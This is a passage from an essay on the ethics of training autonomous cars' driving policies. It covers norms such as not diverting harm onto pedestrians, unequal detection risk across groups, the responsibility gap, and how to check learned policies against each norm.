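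The norm for programmers has to apply to what the car does once a conflict has arisen, so the risk from a learned policy should be measured per swerve rather than per mile. Suppose a car mounts an occupied pavement once in a billion miles and kills someone in 10% of those cases. That is one death per 10 billion miles, which looks negligible, but it is also one death per ten swerves. A developer might argue that training imposes only the per-mile risk on pedestrians. But a programmer who had written an instruction to mount the pavement could say the same, because dilemmas are just as rare for her car, and the norm would then never have bound anybody.

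The carry-over view is therefore close to right about this norm. Trainers should look for swerves into occupied safe spaces and suppress them, adding a rule layer if more training does not work. But they can owe pedestrians only thorough precautions, because they cannot test the car in every novel conflict. The norm is well suited to a written rule because it depends on where people are and where the car may go. This is partly why Lawlor prefers it to a norm based on blame, since a car could not tell whether a pedestrian had run into the road or a gust of wind had blown her there. Nyholm reports that Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen, by contrast, think it does matter who created the danger.

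Lawlor also argues that his rule makes cars predictable. If cautious people know that cars will not swerve onto the pavement, they can protect themselves by staying there, and nobody else's recklessness can put them in a car's way. A car that happens to avoid pavements in tests offers less of this benefit, because pedestrians need to know the rule and have some reason to believe the car will follow it.

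### What trolley intuitions can teach

Lawlor's argument for safe spaces starts from an intuition about the person on the pavement, and philosophers disagree about how much such intuitions prove. He compares trolley cases, which are deliberately unlike real traffic, to laboratory experiments. The philosopher changes one feature of a case, sees whether people's judgements change, and looks for a principle that explains why.

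Peter Königs, another philosopher, doubts that these judgements reveal anything about morality. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, because people judge the switch and the footbridge differently although the two cases seem alike in every respect that matters. Philosophers have looked for a principle that explains the difference for more than 40 years without agreeing on one, and some of the judgements seem arbitrary. Joshua Greene found that most people condemn pushing the man off the bridge, while a majority accept dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. Königs concludes that intuitions about trolley cases probably respond to irrelevant details, and that nobody should rely on intuitions about similar car crashes either.

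Königs recommends starting from more general judgements, for instance that it is worse to kill many people than a few, or that people who travel by car should not shift risks onto pedestrians and cyclists. This advice suits a training team, which can use a general principle to compare whole training regimes but may have no way to act on a verdict about one crash. It also counts against training a car on answers to the Moral Machine, which are the intuitions he distrusts. He doubts only intuitions about dilemmas where somebody must be sacrificed, so his argument is no reason to ignore raters who compare two ways of passing a parked van.

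His inference is open to question, since philosophers may have failed to find a single principle because several considerations matter at once, rather than because none does. Lawlor's rule can also be defended without the intuition that led him to it. People can plan around cars that stay off pavements, which is a general consideration of the kind Königs accepts. Lawlor's verdict on the 1% risk is harder to defend, because it rests mainly on a comparison with a surgeon in another imaginary case.

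### Treating people alike

A norm against sorting people by personal characteristics can concern intention or risk. Anyone can check a hand-written planner for intentional sorting by searching the code for conditions that mention age or sex. A learned policy may contain no such condition and still put some groups at greater risk, so it could satisfy a norm about intention while violating one about risk.

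In 2023, for example, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on 8,311 street images, in which they had labelled pedestrians by apparent sex, age and skin tone. Detection accuracy was about 20% higher for adults than for children and about 7.5% higher for people with light skin than for people with dark skin. It hardly differed between men and women. The skin-tone gap grew in poor light. In a later version of the study, the team emphasised the age gap most, which was again about 20%, and reported that a gap between men and women appeared at night.

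These detectors are several years old and use only camera images, so the figures are weak evidence of the risk from a current robotaxi that also uses lidar and radar. They do show that unequal risk can arise without anyone programming it. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h immediately detects an adult 20 metres ahead and stops in 14 metres. If it takes half a second longer to detect a child at the same distance, it hits the child at about 11 km/h.

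The lapse view would excuse the developers, because nobody decided that children should count for less. That does not matter to the child's parents, at least once a test has revealed the gap. A company that knows about the gap and does nothing is accepting a higher risk for children, whatever it intended. Germany's ethics code does not settle whether an unintended difference counts as a forbidden distinction. Morally, the norm should cover both deliberate and unintended differences, but deliberately assigning less value to a group is worse than failing to correct a gap that is hard to close.

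To find such gaps, testers have to sort people into groups themselves. Li and colleagues could measure the gap by age only because they labelled each pedestrian as an adult or a child. A company that refused on principle to record age or skin tone could not tell whether its cars treated people alike. Making detection worse for adults would close the gap without helping any child, so the aim should be to improve detection for the group that fares worst.

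The norm allows the car to behave differently around different people. Children run into the road more often than adults do, so a car can slow down more for them without any assumption about whose life is worth more.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine can do the right thing and still be morally objectionable, because it cannot act for the right reasons. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who may do everything a good soldier would do but is not moved by moral considerations. They think sending him to kill people would be troubling even if he made no mistakes, and that sending an autonomous weapon would be no better. They also argue that no list of rules can replace moral judgement, which requires sensitivity to the details of each situation.

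The argument about rules has less force against a learned policy, which does not follow a written list and can respond to details that nobody wrote down. The argument about reasons applies equally to learned policies and hand-written code. A hand-written program that brakes for a child carries out an instruction without caring about the child. No car has ever satisfied the norm of acting for the right reasons, so replacing written rules with learning changes nothing here. Purves and his colleagues concede that asking what a car should do may sound like asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed. They also accept that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, can outweigh their objection. An autonomous car is also easier to defend than an autonomous weapon, because its purpose does not include killing.

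The norm does make sense for the people who train the car. Two teams might both train their cars to leave cyclists plenty of room, one because cyclists are easily hurt and the other because crashes with cyclists get into the newspapers. The cars may behave identically at first. But if the newspapers lose interest, the second team has no reason to keep the behaviour when it retrains the policy, and it never had a reason to protect people whose injuries go unreported. The team's reasons matter to the public because they affect how later versions will behave.

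Outsiders can look for those reasons in the team's records of why it chose particular data and penalties. With the car, they can only check whether its behaviour depends on the features that would justify it, regardless of what its reasoning trace contains. The earlier test does this by removing the van from the street scene.

### Decisions made by many people in advance

The last of the five norms is that whoever decides must be able to justify the decision and answer for it. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids explained in 2016 why this looks different for a car than for the bystander at the switch. The bystander acts alone, within seconds, and knows exactly what will happen. With a car, many people decide together how it will behave in a crash, long before any crash happens. They have to estimate risks, and they can and should take into account every consideration they think relevant. They will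 also face questions about legal responsibility. In a philosophy seminar, Nyholm writes, a student who asks whether you would go to jail for pushing the man off the bridge is usually told to set that question aside, but engineers and managers cannot do so.

Lawlor replies that philosophers can bring in any consideration they like by inventing another trolley case. That may be true, but it does not affect Nyholm and Smids's point about the people who decide. A company that had two years to decide cannot plead, as someone with two seconds could, that there was no time to think, and it should be able to show which alternatives it compared.

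Nyholm and Smids's description of crash settings fits a training regime even better, because more people contribute to a training regime, further in advance, and its effects are less certain. Training also bears on whether every car should have the same "ethics settings", a question Nyholm (2018) discusses in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. In a policy like GIGAFLOW's, where the reward weights are an input, a company could in principle let owners adjust them. An owner who lowered the penalty for collisions would change how the car passed cyclists on every journey, not only what it did in a crash. This strengthens the case for common settings beyond Gogoll and Müller's argument.

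Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, go further and deny that the choice of values for such software is a moral question. On their account, a moral question is about what I should do, given other people's interests, while a political question is about what we should do, given our shared ends and the means available. For example, whether to resign over a dangerous design is a moral question for an engineer, but how much delay to accept for cars on public roads to reduce a risk to pedestrians is a political one.

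Their distinction is useful even if one thinks that political decisions have to meet moral standards too. Most of the people a training regime puts at risk never bought the car, so a company cannot justify the regime by pointing to its customers' preferences. A parliament can settle part of the matter, for example by forbidding cars to rank people or setting a minimum ratio between two penalties, but it cannot decide which of several million clips to keep. The people who do decide that have to be ready to explain their choices.

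### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. The makers of a machine that learns cannot do this, because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned, and its users cannot either. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible when such a machine causes harm, and he called this the responsibility gap. His argument is the most systematic defence of the lapse view.

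His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold. A company can reduce the problem by testing a centrally trained policy before release, but it still cannot predict how the car will behave in a novel conflict.

The usual reply is that responsibility does not require so much control. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, but he is still to blame if he does, because he knew the risk and took it. Developers choose what to train on, how thoroughly to test and whether to release the car. If they take a risk they cannot justify, the unpredictability of the particular crash does not excuse them.

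Even when developers do everything anyone could reasonably ask, the car may still kill someone. Perhaps nobody is then to blame, but blame is only one form of responsibility, as the philosopher Daniel Tigard stressed in 2021 when he denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. The company can still owe the family an explanation and compensation, and owe everyone else a correction. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that users of autonomous cars could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose a small risk on others. This would provide compensation, but not an explanation of why the car acted as it did.

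Companies have treated these duties separately in practice. Nyholm recalls that when a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, the company accepted partial responsibility and promised software that would better predict how buses behave. After a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot the same year, Tesla denied responsibility but promised to improve its sensors. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber suspended its tests there and offered her family a settlement, which Nyholm regards as an attempt to avoid legal accountability. A company that has promised a correction, paid or accepted blame may still owe the other two.

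Comparing developers with driving instructors helps to show why responsibility stays with the developers. An instructor is not normally responsible for a crash that a former pupil causes years later, because the pupil has become responsible for her own driving. She can understand why she should slow down near a school, and people can blame her if she doesn't. A car cannot take over responsibility like this. The instructor could also rely on what the pupil knew before her first lesson, including that a cardboard box with legs probably has a child inside. The trainers of a driving policy cannot assume any knowledge that did not come from the training.

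The comparison with a dog, which Basl and Behrends use to explain machine learning, is closer. A dog cannot answer for a bite, so its owner has to, even if the owner never wanted it to bite. Developers have more to answer for than dog owners because they have far more control. They chose the design and the reward, they can test the policy in a million simulated conflicts before it drives near people, and they can replace it in every car at once. They are worse off in another respect, because a learned policy may fail without warning, whereas people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and recognise a growl.

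Learning makes it harder to identify who within the company is responsible for a car's behaviour. A line of code has an author and someone who approved it, but a learned swerve may result from one team's choice of training clips, another's penalty for delay and a third's decision about which test failures to tolerate, each of which seemed reasonable at the time. The company can prevent this problem by recording these choices and making a named person responsible for approving the whole training regime. A company that keeps no such record and then says that nobody decided has itself caused the problem.

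### Checks on written code and on learned policies

All five norms still bind somebody when behaviour is learned, but reading the software is no longer enough to tell whether a company has complied.

| Norm | What it concerns | Check on written code | Check on a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | Risk | Work out the expected harm of the option that the crash rule selects | Compare total harm in all driving, including crashes, under the alternative training regimes |
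| Do not divert harm onto a bystander | Action | Look for instructions that let the car enter an occupied pavement or lane | Simulate dilemmas, count swerves into people in safe spaces, and test whether a rule layer blocks them |
| Do not sort people by personal characteristics | Intention and risk | Search for age, sex and similar traits in the inputs and conditions | Swap the people in otherwise identical scenes, and compare detection and collision rates between groups |
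| Act for the right reasons | Intention | Read why the programmers adopted each rule | Read why the team chose its data and penalties, then remove the feature that would justify an action and see whether the car still performs it |
| Be able to justify and answer for the decision | Justification | Ask whoever approved the rule to defend it | Ask whoever approved the regime which alternatives they compared and which known failures they accepted |
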